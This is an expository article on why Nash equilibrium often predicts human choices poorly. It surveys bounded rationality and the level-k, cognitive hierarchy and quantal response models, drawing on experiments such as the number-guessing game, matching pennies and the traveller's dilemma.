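# Bounded rationality in human and organisational decisions: why Nash equilibrium predicts poorly and what replaces it

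## What Nash equilibrium assumes and how its predictions are tested

Game theory studies situations in which each participant's result depends on the choices of others as well as their own. Economists call these situations games, and they include price wars and arms races as well as poker. The players may be people, firms or governments. To predict what they will do, economists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a concept that the mathematician John Nash introduced in 1950. Its predictions often fail, especially when people play a game for the first time. But the failures follow patterns, and since the 1990s researchers have built models of noisy or limited reasoning that describe those patterns and in many settings predict choices better.

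A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff, given what the player believes the others will do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to what the others actually do, so no player could gain by changing only their own strategy.

### A small game, solved by hand

Rowena and Colin want to spend the evening together but cannot reach each other, and each must go either to the café or to the harbour. Both prefer the café. The names and payoffs come from Aumann and Brandenburger's *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995), but the story does not. Rowena's payoff comes first in each cell.

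| | Colin: café | Colin: harbour |
|---|---|---|
| **Rowena: café** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Rowena: harbour** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Colin goes to the café, Rowena gets 2 by going there and 0 by going to the harbour, and the same holds for Colin if Rowena goes to the café. Both going to the café is therefore an equilibrium. Both going to the harbour is also an equilibrium, even though each gets only 1, because either of them would get 0 by switching alone.

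In the third equilibrium, the players use mixed strategies, meaning they choose at random with fixed probabilities. Let p be the probability that Colin goes to the café. Rowena expects 2p from the café and 1 − p from the harbour, which are equal when p = 1/3. She does better at the café if p is higher and at the harbour if p is lower, so she is willing to randomise only when p is exactly 1/3. The payoffs are symmetric, so Colin is willing to randomise only if Rowena also goes to the café with probability 1/3. They then meet with probability 1/9 + 4/9 = 5/9, and each expects a payoff of 2/3, which is less than the 1 they would each get by always meeting at the harbour. They choose the café less often, even though it is the better place, because each player's probabilities have to keep the other indifferent.

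### Best responses and correct beliefs

Suppose Rowena has heard that Colin is heading for the café, while Colin has heard that Rowena is heading for the harbour. She goes to the café, he goes to the harbour, and both get nothing. Each made the best response to what they believed, but their beliefs were wrong.

Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, describe equilibrium as two assumptions, that players choose rationally and that their beliefs about each other are correct. Most of its problems come from the second. Aumann and Brandenburger showed that two players can reach equilibrium by reasoning alone if each knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows the other's conjecture, meaning the probabilities the other assigns to one's own choices. The proof considers any choice that Colin thinks Rowena might make.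 He knows her payoffs, that she is rational, and what she expects of him, so that choice must be a best response to her expectation. The same holds for her view of him, so the two conjectures form an equilibrium.

With three or more players, the conditions are stricter. The players' beliefs may differ only because they have received different information, and their conjectures must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since people can also reach an equilibrium by accident.

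Rowena can read the payoffs off the table, and she may trust Colin to be rational, but if they have never played before, she may not know what he expects her to do. Going to the café is a best response to one belief, and going to the harbour is a best response to another. So even if both are rational, both know it, and both know that they know it, every cell of the table remains possible. In more complicated games, working out the equilibrium also takes circular reasoning, because each player's best choice depends on the other's. Crawford and colleagues conclude from a large body of experiments that people avoid such reasoning when they first play a game, before any feedback. Expert advisers do not remove the difficulty, because each side would still need to know that the other side's advisers follow equilibrium logic.

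### Learning, competition and large stakes

*Testing game theory* (Weibull, 2000) points out that Nash's 1950 thesis contains two interpretations of Nash equilibrium. In one, fully informed, rational players meet exactly once. In the other, which Nash called the "mass-action" interpretation, members of large populations repeatedly meet at random and choose based on what they have seen of past play, without needing to know much about the game.

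This learning defence is good where it applies. Crawford and colleagues accept that players with enough experience of similar games tend strongly towards equilibrium. But some games have no precedent, and they mention the US government's auction of radio spectrum as a case where first responses mattered in themselves. First responses can also determine which equilibrium players learn. In a town full of Rowenas and Colins, if more than a third start out going to the café, it becomes the better choice and everyone drifts there. If fewer than a third do, everyone ends up at the harbour.

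In *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Herbert Simon (1978) disputed a common argument among economists that competition leaves only firms that behave as if they maximised profit, because those that choose badly lose money and vanish. He observed that a firm needs positive profit to survive, but not maximum profit. He also thought that the market data economists cited for maximisation could not settle the matter. For instance, they cited downward-sloping demand curves, but Gary Becker, who was no critic of the classical theory, had shown that a price rise cuts purchases under many decision rules, including irrational ones, because it shrinks what buyers can afford. Milton Friedman had argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions. Simon replied that researchers can watch decisions being made, so predictions about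 individual decisions count as tests too.

The remaining defence is that people get things right when enough money is at stake, and the evidence supports it only in part. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested it in *Cognitive Biases* (2023) on 1,236 students in Nairobi, using well-known puzzles about probability, logic and misleading intuitions. The largest bonus was 100 times the standard laboratory payment and exceeded a month's income. Students offered it took about 40% longer to answer, but their error rates still ranged from 40% to 90%. Performance improved by a statistically significant amount in only one of six tasks, a set of trick questions where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. These were puzzles for one person, however, and the same article cites several experiments in which higher stakes raised the share of equilibrium play in games.

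### Simon's bounded rationality and the firm that follows routines

Simon's doubts went back to a field study of Milwaukee's playgrounds in 1934–35. The school board and the public works department ran them jointly, and the two heads agreed on the programme's aims but quarrelled constantly over how to divide spending between maintenance and supervising play. Simon's economics books implied that they should balance the marginal return of one against that of the other. He concluded that they could not, because nobody could measure how spending affected results, and because one administrator saw a playground as a patch of green in a grey city while the other saw it as a place where children played together with adult guidance.

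This led to Simon's book *Administrative Behavior* (1947) and the idea of bounded rationality, decision-making limited by information, attention, time and computing ability. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) made the idea more exact. In one example, someone selling a house sets an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it. Simon later called this satisficing. The acceptable level, or aspiration, rises when good offers are plentiful and falls when they are not. Simon also estimated that eight moves by each side from the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. By searching only for clearly won positions, he cut the lines worth examining to fewer than 100. He thought people manage at best an "extremely crude and simplified approximation" to the rationality of game-theoretical models.

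Richard Cyert and James March applied the idea to firms in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), which grew out of field studies of company decisions. Their firm is a collection of departments whose goals partly conflict. It attends to those goals one after another, follows standing procedures for most of what it does, looks for alternatives mainly when a problem turns up, and adjusts its targets in light of past results. *Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model*, a later study of two such firms in competition, uses the book's main concepts under the names quasi-resolution of conflict, uncertainty avoidance, problem-driven search and organisational learning. This is awkward for game theory, because such a firm may never compute its best response, so a competitor would do well to study its routines.

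### Three ways to repair the model

Simon's theory deals mostly with one decision-maker facing an environment. A theory of games must also explain what boundedly rational players expect of each other. Economists have built several such accounts by relaxing one equilibrium assumption at a time.

Quantal response models drop the assumption that players always choose their best option. Players choose better options more often, and mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer. A parameter called precision sets how strongly choices depend on payoffs. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), all players choose in this noisy way and correctly expect the noise in the others' choices. Crawford and colleagues object that keeping correct beliefs makes QRE even more demanding than Nash equilibrium as a description of thought, since each player must solve the same circular problem with everyone's errors included.

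Level-k models still assume that players best-respond to their beliefs, but not that those beliefs are correct. A level-0 player chooses naively, usually at random, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. In the cognitive hierarchy model, each player instead responds to a mixture of all lower levels. A level-1 Rowena assumes Colin tosses a coin, expects 1 from the café and 1/2 from the harbour, and goes to the café. A level-2 Colin foresees this and goes there too. They reach the better equilibrium though neither has reasoned about equilibrium. This happens often in simple games, and it is one reason why equilibrium can predict behaviour correctly even when players don't reason as it assumes. In more complex games, players at the low levels, where most people seem to be, depart from equilibrium.

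People also neglect what others know. If a stable hand offers a bet against his own stable's horse, his offer is evidence that the horse will lose, but a bettor who thinks only about the odds will miss it. In a cursed equilibrium, players underestimate how much others' actions reveal about what they know. A level-k model can produce the same mistake for a different reason, because a player who assumes that his opponent chooses at random will infer nothing from the opponent's choice.

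### When the payoffs are wrong

All of these models take the payoffs as given, and sometimes the assumed payoffs are wrong. In the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues brought into the laboratory in the early 1980s, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. If both care only about their own money, the responder should accept any positive amount and the proposer should offer the least possible. This prediction uses subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter version of Nash equilibrium that excludes threats nobody would carry out. In experiments, the most common offer is around half, and proposers who try to keep two-thirds or more run a serious risk of refusal.

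Weibull considers a simplified ultimatum game in which the proposer either splits 100 evenly, which ends the game, or proposes 90 for himself and 10 for the responder, who can refuse and leave both with nothing. Predicting that he offers 10 and she accepts requires assuming that she prefers 10 for herself and 90 for him to nothing for both, that she acts on her preferences, that he knows both of these things, that he prefers 90 to 50, and that he acts on his preferences. A refusal shows that at least one of these assumptions is false but not which one, although for many people it is clearly the first, about the responder's preferences.

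In a formula that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999, the responder loses α units of payoff for every unit by which the proposer ends up ahead of her. Accepting 10 out of 100 is then worth 10 − 80α and refusing is worth 0, so she refuses whenever α is above 1/8, without any error of reasoning. A selfish proposer who knows her α will offer the smallest share she will accept, as equilibrium now predicts. This payoff is still too simple, because responders also care about the proposer's alternatives. They are more willing to accept a lopsided offer if his only other option was to keep everything.

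Raising the stakes might show whether refusals are carefully considered choices, but the results conflict. Cameron (1995), in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, ran the experiment in Indonesia for up to three times the participants' monthly spending and found responders as willing as before to refuse a given percentage. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, used much higher stakes in Indian villages and prompted proposers to make low offers to get enough of them to study. According to a summary of that experiment, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games* (2015), responders still refused more than a quarter of the offers with about a month's income at stake, but only one in 24 with about a year's income at stake.

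The Fehr–Schmidt formula cannot produce that drop in refusals, because multiplying every sum by 1,000 leaves the threshold for α at 1/8. People may care about fairness, but their concern may not grow in proportion to the money. Or some refusals may be random mistakes, which become rarer as they cost more. Refusal rates alone do not distinguish between these explanations.

### Fit and prediction

An analyst who can choose the payoffs after seeing the choices can make equilibrium fit nearly anything, and models that modify equilibrium can be too flexible in the same way. Crawford and colleagues cite a result by Philip Haile and co-authors (2008) that quantal response equilibrium (QRE) can fit any data set with only one observation for each player in each game, if the researcher can choose the distribution of errors. Requiring that better options always attract more choices reduces this flexibility,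 and so does using one set of parameters across several games.

The usual safeguard comes from statistics and machine learning. A model overfits when its adjustable parameters capture accidents of the data at hand, so researchers set the parameters on one part of the data and score the model on another. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017), in *Predicting human behavior in unrepeated, simultaneous-move games*, did this with ten published data sets, 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices. They kept every choice from a given game on the same side of the split, which means that each test used games that had played no part in setting the parameters. They repeated the exercise over many random splits and scored each model by the probability it had given to the choices people actually made. (Others use a score called completeness, which puts random guessing at 0% and the best available predictor at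 100%.)

Plain Nash equilibrium fails such a test. In 82% of the games, every equilibrium gave probability zero to an action that at least one subject chose, and a single such choice makes the whole data set impossible under the model. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore let each player choose at random some of the time. Where a game had several equilibria, they reported the average score and the scores of the best- and worst-fitting ones. Averaged over equilibria, the amended version still predicted worse than every behavioural model on all but two data sets. One of those two drew its subjects from fourth- and fifth-year finance and accounting students, which may be why equilibrium did well there. The strongest of the published models combined noisy choice with at most two steps of reasoning.

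## The number-guessing game and models of limited reasoning

In the guessing game, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a fixed prize, which is split if players tie. Economists also call it the beauty contest, because in 1936 John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will find prettiest. Investors, like those readers, must guess what others will choose while the others are guessing too. The version with numbers comes from Alain Ledoux, who used it in 1981 to separate some 4,000 tied entrants in a French puzzle magazine's competition. According to *A Historical Note on the Beauty Contest*, economists had forgotten his role until he turned up among more than 6,000 chess players who entered an online version.

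### Why the equilibrium is zero

The average cannot exceed 100, so two-thirds of it cannot exceed 66.7. Guessing above 66.7 is therefore never better than guessing 66.7 and sometimes worse, so a rational player can rule it out. If she trusts the others to be rational too, she expects nobody to guess above 66.7, so the target cannot exceed 44.4. If she also trusts them to expect the same of each other, the ceiling falls to 29.6, then to 19.8, and so on. After n rounds it is 100 × (2/3)ⁿ, which drops below 1 in the twelfth round and keeps shrinking towards 0, so 0 is the only guess that is never ruled out.

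A shorter proof, in Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, supposes that there is an equilibrium in which somebody sometimes names a positive number. Take the highest number that anyone names. Two-thirds of the average must lie below it, so whoever named it could improve their chance of winning by going lower, which contradicts the assumption that it was a best response. (If players may name only whole numbers, everyone naming 1 is an equilibrium as well.)

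The arithmetic is easy, but each further round of reasoning is harder to trust, since the twelfth round requires a player to believe that the others believe that the others believe, and so on, that everyone is rational.

### What people chose

Rosemarie Nagel seated groups of 15 to 18 people far apart in a classroom and had each group play four rounds. After each round she wrote all the numbers on the blackboard without names, along with the average and the target. The winner of each round got 20 German marks, about $13. Four groups, 67 people in all, played the two-thirds version.

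Nobody chose 0 in the first round. The average was 36.7, and one person in ten chose a number above 67, which even the first step of eliminating dominated choices rules out. Choices clustered around 33 and 22. Nearly half fell between 30 and 37 or between 20 and 25, with few in the gap, and at most one player in ten went noticeably lower. Two-thirds of the average was about 25, so the people near 22 had judged the others well, and anyone who had worked out the equilibrium and played it would have done badly.

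The bunching also shows roughly where people started. Elimination gives upper limits of 66.7, 44.4, 29.6 and 19.8, none of which is 33. But a player who supposes that the others choose at random will expect an average of about 50 and choose two-thirds of that, 33.3. Someone who expects everybody to reason that way will choose 22.2. Nagel checked this by changing the multiplier. With one-half, most choices lay near 25 or 12.5. With four-thirds, elimination rules out nothing, and everyone naming 0 and everyone naming 100 are both equilibria, yet choices still collected around 50 × 4/3 and 50 × (4/3)². A starting point of 50 fits the results for all three multipliers, which is better evidence than a fit to any one of them.

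Over the four rounds, the median choice in the two-thirds groups fell from between 28 and 35 to between 3 and 10, and 163 of the 201 choices after the first round were lower than the same player's previous choice. But players did not seem to have learned to reason further ahead. When Nagel took the previous round's average as the new starting point, the most common choice in every round was still about two steps below it.

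She found a simpler rule that fitted better. Suppose the last average was 36 and a player names 30, which is 83% of that average, but the new target turns out to be 18, or 50% of it. The player has cut too little, so the rule predicts a proportionally larger cut next time. Players adjusted in the predicted direction 73% of the time. They therefore moved towards equilibrium, as the learning defence predicts, but by correcting their last mistake rather than by working through the elimination.

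### Thousands of newspaper readers

Nagel's students had about five minutes to think and competed for a small prize. In 1997 three publications ran the same contest among their readers, who had at least a week. The economist Richard Thaler organised the *Financial Times* contest, which offered two club-class return flights to New York or Chicago. The Spanish business daily *Expansión* and the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* offered cash prizes worth about $800 and $600. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) compared the results.

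| Contest | Entries | Average | Winning number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Financial Times* | 1,476 | 18.9 | 13 |
| *Expansión* | 3,696 | 25.5 | 16.99 |
| *Spektrum* | 2,728 | 22.1 | 14.7 |

The peaks at 33 and 22 appeared again, along with a new one at 0 or 1. There was little between the second or third step and the equilibrium, and none of the entrants who explained their choice had stopped at exactly four steps, hence the article's title. A statistical model that sorted the newspaper entries into groups put 11% at one step, 23% at two, 12% at three and 27% near the equilibrium, and treated the remaining 27% as random. The share near the equilibrium was zero for the laboratory students and 55% for a mostly professional group of game theorists and economists.

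More time and training evidently bring more people to the equilibrium, but reaching it did not help them win. Nagel and colleagues read 50 comments from *Spektrum* entrants who had described the whole process down to 0. Of these entrants, 21 chose 0 or 1, and the other 29 chose higher numbers because they doubted that everybody else would reach 0. A school class in Göttingen worked out that the multiplication could be repeated endlessly, judged that the magazine's readers were sophisticated, and sent in 0.0228623. Entrants who gathered evidence did better. Of the 21 who said they had first tried the game on friends or pupils, half chose a number between 12 and 17, which contained the winning numbers of all three contests, compared with 14% of entrants overall.

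The comments make the numbers harder to interpret, because an entry of 15 may come from someone who reasoned three steps and stopped, or from someone who reasoned all the way to 0 and then chose a higher number.

### Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy

Level-k turns the pattern into a model. Level 0 averages 50, and each level best-responds to the one below, so level k names 50 × (2/3)ᵏ, which gives 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8 for the first three levels. (Each player's own number pulls the average down a little, so the exact best response to 50 in a group of 16 is 32.6. Nagel saw no sign that anyone bothered with this.)

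In this model, players' beliefs become less accurate as they reason through more steps. A level-3 player thinks that everyone else is exactly level 2, which is further from the truth than a level-1 player's belief that everyone else chooses at random. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) proposes instead that a player who takes k steps correctly judges the relative proportions of players who take fewer steps, but overlooks those who take k steps or more.

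That requires a distribution of steps. Taking one more step means redoing all the earlier computations and adding a new one, so they assumed that the ratio of k-step to (k − 1)-step players shrinks in proportion to 1/k. The distribution with this property is the Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!

where f(k) is the share of players who take k steps and τ (tau) is the average number of steps. A k-step player believes that the share of h-step players, for each h below k, is f(h) divided by f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1).

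With τ = 1.5, 22% of players take no steps of reasoning, 33% take one and 25% take two. A two-step player assumes that all the others take no steps or one, in the ratio 40 to 60, and so expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and names two-thirds of that, 26.7. A three-step player expects 28% of the others to guess randomly, 41% to name 33.3 and 31% to name 26.7. That gives an average of 35.9, so the player names 23.9.

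| Steps | Share of players (τ = 1.5) | Level-k choice | Hierarchy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | random, average 50 | random, average 50 |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

The choices in the last column settle at about 22.3 instead of approaching 0. This is two-thirds of the average that the model predicts for the whole group, so a very good reasoner in a population of limited ones should choose it.

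Camerer and colleagues estimated τ, the average number of steps of reasoning players use, in 24 sets of guessing-game data and found a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. Estimates were between 1 and 1.6 for company chief executives, healthy 80-year-olds and American high-school students, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. The median across 60 games of other kinds was 1.55, and they suggested 1.5 as a reasonable guess for a new game. Researchers have since estimated similar hierarchies for power companies and film audiences.

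Camerer and colleagues chose τ for each guessing game to reproduce the average guess, so matching the average is not evidence for the cognitive hierarchy model. The positions of the clusters are a better test, and the model predicts them less well than level-k does. For Nagel's students the estimated τ is 1.1, so the model predicts that two-step players choose 27.5, which lies in the gap where she found few choices. For the newspaper entrants τ is 3, and the fitted model predicts that the most common number is 24, when it was 1. No value of τ can make the model predict a large group that reasons all the way to 0 and chooses it.

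### Other games, same hierarchy

The case for the hierarchy rests more on its performance in other games. Suppose a market has room for only some of the firms that might enter, and all of them decide at once. Entrants earn 1 each if the market can hold them all and 0 if it can't, while firms that stay out earn 0.5. In equilibrium, the number that enter is close to the number the market can hold. Participants in experiments come surprisingly close to this on their first attempt, and Daniel Kahneman wrote that to a psychologist "it looks like magic".

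In the cognitive hierarchy model, random players enter half the time, and one-step players enter only if there is room for more than half of the players. With τ = 1.5, two-step players believe that 40% of the others are random and 60% are one-step. If the market has room for 30%, they expect only 20% to enter, so they go in. If it has room for 70%, they expect 80% to enter, so they stay out. Two-step players therefore enter when people who think less leave room, and entry rises with the size of the market although nobody has solved for the equilibrium. The random players explain why too many people enter small markets and too few enter large ones, as experiments also find. Plain level-k fits worse because its levels alternate between entering and staying out. Averaging over them gives a single jump in entry at one-half, whereas entry in the data rises smoothly.

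The model also predicts that large groups cooperate less easily. In a simple example, each member of a group chooses between a safe option worth 0.4 and a joint project that pays 1 if everyone joins and 0 otherwise. Everyone joining and nobody joining are both equilibria at any group size. A one-step player assumes that the others choose at random. With one partner, she sees a 1/2 chance that the project succeeds, and joins. With two partners the chance is 1/4, and she takes the safe option. Players who take more steps make the same choice as she does in each case. Experiments find that larger groups more often end up in the worse equilibrium.

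But the model fails badly in the two-player guessing game. With only two numbers, two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower one, so 0 can never lose, and everybody who takes at least one step of reasoning should choose it. At τ = 1.5, the model predicts that 78% of players will. Some Caltech students did choose 0, but the Caltech average was still 21.7, and students at a nearby community college averaged 54. The failure concerns more than the number of steps people take. A number like 54 is as good as 0 only for someone certain that the opponent will go higher, and few players can have been certain of that. Many of them probably did not work out a best response at all, though both models assume that everyone above level 0 does.

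### What does level 0 do?

In the guessing game, 50 is an obvious place to start. In other games, the researcher has to decide what a naive player would do, and the predictions for all higher levels of reasoning depend on that decision.

The longest argument about this concerns a hide-and-seek game. A hider puts a treasure in one of four boxes labelled A, B, A and A, and a seeker opens one. In equilibrium both choose each box a quarter of the time. In experiments both favour the third box, and seekers do so even more than hiders, so seekers find the treasure more often than equilibrium predicts. A level-0 player who chooses evenly cannot explain this, because every box is then equally good for a level-1 player. In 2007 Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri proposed that level 0 is drawn to whatever stands out. B stands out by its label and the end boxes by their position, so the third box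 is the least noticeable. A level-1 hider therefore puts the treasure there, and a level-2 seeker looks there.

Wolff, in *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model*, tested whether the third box is the least noticeable. He asked 405 people to pick a box outside any game, and 38% picked B, 35% the third box, 21% the first and only 6% the last. Five other measures, including ratings and guesses about what others would pick, also did not single out the third box as least noticeable. If the 405 picks are used to measure how noticeable each box is, a level-1 hider would choose the last box, which is not what hiders do. None of the six measures gave a level-k model that predicted hide-and-seek well.

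Wolff amended the model to let players follow what stands out whenever their payoffs are equal, and it then fitted hide-and-seek closely. But it failed in a discoordination game, where players want to end up in different boxes, even when he used each person's own ratings as that person's level 0. An earlier experiment by Shaun Hargreaves Heap and co-authors had found that no single pattern of salience could explain behaviour in hide-and-seek, coordination and discoordination games played on the same boxes. Crawford replied that coordination games do not belong in the test, because players there may reason as a team and look for the rule that would work best if everyone followed it. That objection is fair, but Wolff's result does not depend on coordination games.

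Defenders of the model generally hold, as Crawford and colleagues explain in their survey, that level 0 describes a player's first naive guess about others, and that researchers should make it uniformly random unless there is a clear reason not to. They allow two exceptions. Level 0 may favour salient labels where labels plainly matter, and it may take messages literally where players can talk before they choose. These rules leave researchers little room to adjust level 0 to fit the data when the options are just numbers. When the options have labels, however, researchers would have to measure beforehand which ones stand out, and when Wolff did so the model lost most of its success.

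### Does a person have a level?

If a level measured how sophisticated a person is, it should carry over from game to game. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2014), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, tested this with four games in which players try to undercut each other and six two-player guessing games. The overall mix of levels resembled that in earlier studies. But a person's level in one family of games had no correlation with their level in the other, and knowing which of two people ranked higher in one family did not help predict who would rank higher in the other. People's levels were moderately consistent within the undercutting games but not at all consistent within the guessing games. Quizzes of strategic reasoning and general intelligence mostly failed to predict levels.

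In an earlier draft, Georganas and colleagues report a more damaging result. They changed the payoffs of a guessing game so that one choice was best whatever the opponent did, but play hardly changed and very few people picked that choice. As in the two-player game where 0 is the obvious choice, many players were apparently not best-responding to a belief.

Defenders of level-k can point to differences in the instructions. Miguel Costa-Gomes and Crawford had used the same kind of guessing game, but with longer instructions and a test that made people calculate best responses before they began, and far more of their subjects matched a level exactly. Georganas and colleagues accept that the instructions and test probably explain the difference. The result supports level-k as a description of people who understand the game, though the test may also have taught them to think in the way the model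 assumes. Levels are also not always so unstable. Camerer told Georganas and colleagues of a set of 22 matrix games in which people's average level in the first half explained 37% of the variation in the second half.

Levels might also shift for good reasons. In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2014) model a player who keeps reasoning until the next step would take more mental effort than it is worth. The effort depends on the person and the worth depends on the payoffs, so higher stakes should lead to more steps. How deeply she plays also depends on her opponent. If she can manage three steps but thinks he manages only one, she should best-respond to a one-step player.

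They tested this with a game in which each of two players names a whole number from 11 to 20 and receives that many tokens. A player who names exactly one less than the opponent earns a bonus of at least 20 tokens, and a tie earns both players an extra 10. A naive player names 20, level 1 names 19, level 2 names 18, and so on down to 11, which is the equilibrium. Raising the bonus changes none of these best responses, so any change in play must come from how far people reason. They also sorted subjects by field of study or test score and told them which group they were facing. People chose lower numbers when the bonus was larger and when they thought their opponents were more sophisticated, as the theory predicts. Camerer and colleagues had found a similar effect in a guessing game with an equilibrium of 72, where raising the stakes from $1 to $4 roughly doubled the estimate of τ.

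Stakes and opponents cannot explain all of the movement, though. Cooper, Fatas and colleagues, in *Consistent Depth of Reasoning in Level-k Models*, had people play 20 games without feedback, in five classes of four closely related games. In one class, two sellers name prices from 110 to 200. The seller with the lower price earns that price, and the other earns a fixed percentage of it, either 20% or 80%. A level-1 seller thinks her rival's price is random, so she sets a higher price when her own percentage is higher. A level-2 seller expects a particular price from her rival and undercuts it by 10, whatever her own percentage is. She does respond to her rival's percentage, because it changes the price she expects. Anyone who keeps to one level should therefore respond to one of the two percentages and ignore the other.

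Only about 20% of subjects clearly kept to one level of reasoning within a given class of games. When Cooper and colleagues fitted a model that also allowed for random mistakes, it still classified 89% of people as switching between levels. About half of these people switched from one game to the next, and the rest switched only between classes of games. People with higher scores on a reasoning test used higher levels but were no more consistent.

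Yet the same model, fitted to four of the classes, predicted the overall pattern of choices in the fifth class well. This worked because the mix of levels in the group stayed roughly the same across classes, even as the individuals at each level changed.

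## Matching pennies, the traveller's dilemma and noisy choice

In the guessing game, people miss equilibrium because they misjudge how far others will reason. In other games, equilibrium implies that changing a player's own payoff should not affect that player's choices, but in practice it affects them a great deal. The simplest case is matching pennies. Two players move at the same time, with Row choosing Top or Bottom and Column choosing Left or Right. Row earns 80 cents at Top-Left or Bottom-Right and 40 cents otherwise, and Column earns 80 cents whenever Row earns 40. An opponent could exploit a predictable player, so in the only equilibrium both players choose at random, with equal probability on each option.

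Suppose Row's payoff at Top-Left rises to $3.20. In the mixed equilibrium, Row still chooses Top half of the time, although most people would expect Row to choose it more often. Row's probabilities have to keep Column indifferent, and Column's payoffs have not changed. Only Column adjusts, choosing Left one time in eight, which keeps Row indifferent between Top and Bottom despite the higher payoff.

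In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) had 50 students at the University of Virginia play each version once, with 25 in each role. In a third version, they cut the Top-Left payoff to 44 cents.

| Row's payoff at Top-Left | Top, equilibrium | Top, observed | Left, equilibrium | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
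| $3.20 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 cents | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

Equilibrium predicts play almost exactly in the symmetric game but is badly wrong about Row in the other two. When Column players chose Left 16% of the time, Row players had good reason to choose Top, which was worth 85 cents on average against 74 for Bottom. Column players seem to have foreseen that most Row players would choose Top, and they did well to choose Right, which paid 78 cents on average against 42 for Left.

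Experience weakens the effect but does not remove it. In a similar game that Jack Ochs ran, Row players still chose Top considerably more than half the time after as many as 50 rounds.

### Small penalties and large ones

Goeree and Holt built ten such pairs, each with one game in which equilibrium predicts well and an altered version in which it predicts poorly. Every student had already played another game for ten rounds, and they earned about $35 on average in two hours, so they had some experience and a financial incentive.

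The most striking pair uses the traveller's dilemma, which Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994. An airline loses two travellers' identical antiques and asks each traveller separately to name the value. It pays both the lower claim, then takes a penalty R from whoever claimed more and gives it to the other. In the experiment, claims could run from 180 to 300 cents. If one traveller claims 300, the other does better by claiming 299 and earning 299 + R, and the same incentive to undercut by one applies at every claim above 180. A rational traveller therefore won't claim 300, one who expects a rational opponent won't claim 299, and so on down to 180. Both travellers claiming 180 is the only equilibrium, whatever the size of R.

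The same 50 students played both versions. When R was 180 cents, close to 80% of them claimed 180, and the average claim was 201. When R was 5 cents, roughly the same share made the highest possible claim, and the average was 280.

Repeating the game did not reliably bring players to equilibrium either. Monica Capra and co-authors had people play it repeatedly with changing partners and claims between 80 and 200 cents. With a penalty of 5 cents, the average claim rose from about 180 in the first round to 196 in the fifth, moving further from the equilibrium claim of 80. With a penalty of 80 cents, which made mistakes more expensive, the average settled at 81.

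Several other pairs of games follow the same pattern. In a minimum-effort game, two players each choose an effort from 110 to 170 and earn the lower of the two efforts minus the cost of their own effort. Any effort that both choose is an equilibrium as long as a unit of effort costs less than 1.

| Game | What changed | Effect on the equilibrium prediction | Observed play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum effort | A unit of effort costs 0.9 instead of 0.1 | None | Most efforts near 170, then most near 110 |
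| Coordination with a safe option | Row earns $4.00 instead of nothing in a cell that a rational Column never allows | None | 80% of pairs reached the better equilibrium, then 32% |
| Threat of punishment | Carrying out the threat costs 2 cents instead of 40 | None, since a rational player never carries it out | 88% of first movers defied the threat; then outcomes split evenly between giving in, defying it safely and suffering punishment |
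| Two rounds of bargaining over $5 | Delay shrinks the sum to $0.50 instead of $2 | First demand should rise from $3.00 to $4.50 | Average demand rose from $2.83 to $3.38 |

In a game devised by David Kreps, about two-thirds of Column players chose the one option that is not part of any Nash equilibrium. That option always paid 30 cents, while each of the others paid at most 20 cents more and could lose them $1 or more. Adding $3 to every payoff, so that nobody could lose money, barely changed the result. But when Goeree and Holt raised the payoffs in one of the equilibrium cells about sevenfold for Row and tenfold for Column, 84% of Column players chose the option in that equilibrium.

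The payoffs in the ten pairs of games were chosen to make the equilibrium prediction fail, so the results do not show how often it fails. They do show that the prediction can succeed by coincidence. A best response depends only on which option pays more, but these players also responded to how much more it paid.

### Explanations that cover only some of the games

Concern for fairness explains some results, such as why people carry out threats that cost them little, but it doesn't explain play in matching pennies. A Column player who hates falling behind will dislike the cell where Row gets $3.20 and Column gets 40 cents. Such a player would be willing to choose Left only if Row chose Bottom more than half of the time, and Row players almost never chose Bottom. Caution doesn't explain the results either. In all three versions of matching pennies, each player's worst payoff is the same for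 both options, and in the traveller's dilemma the safest claim is 180, which few people made when the penalty was small.

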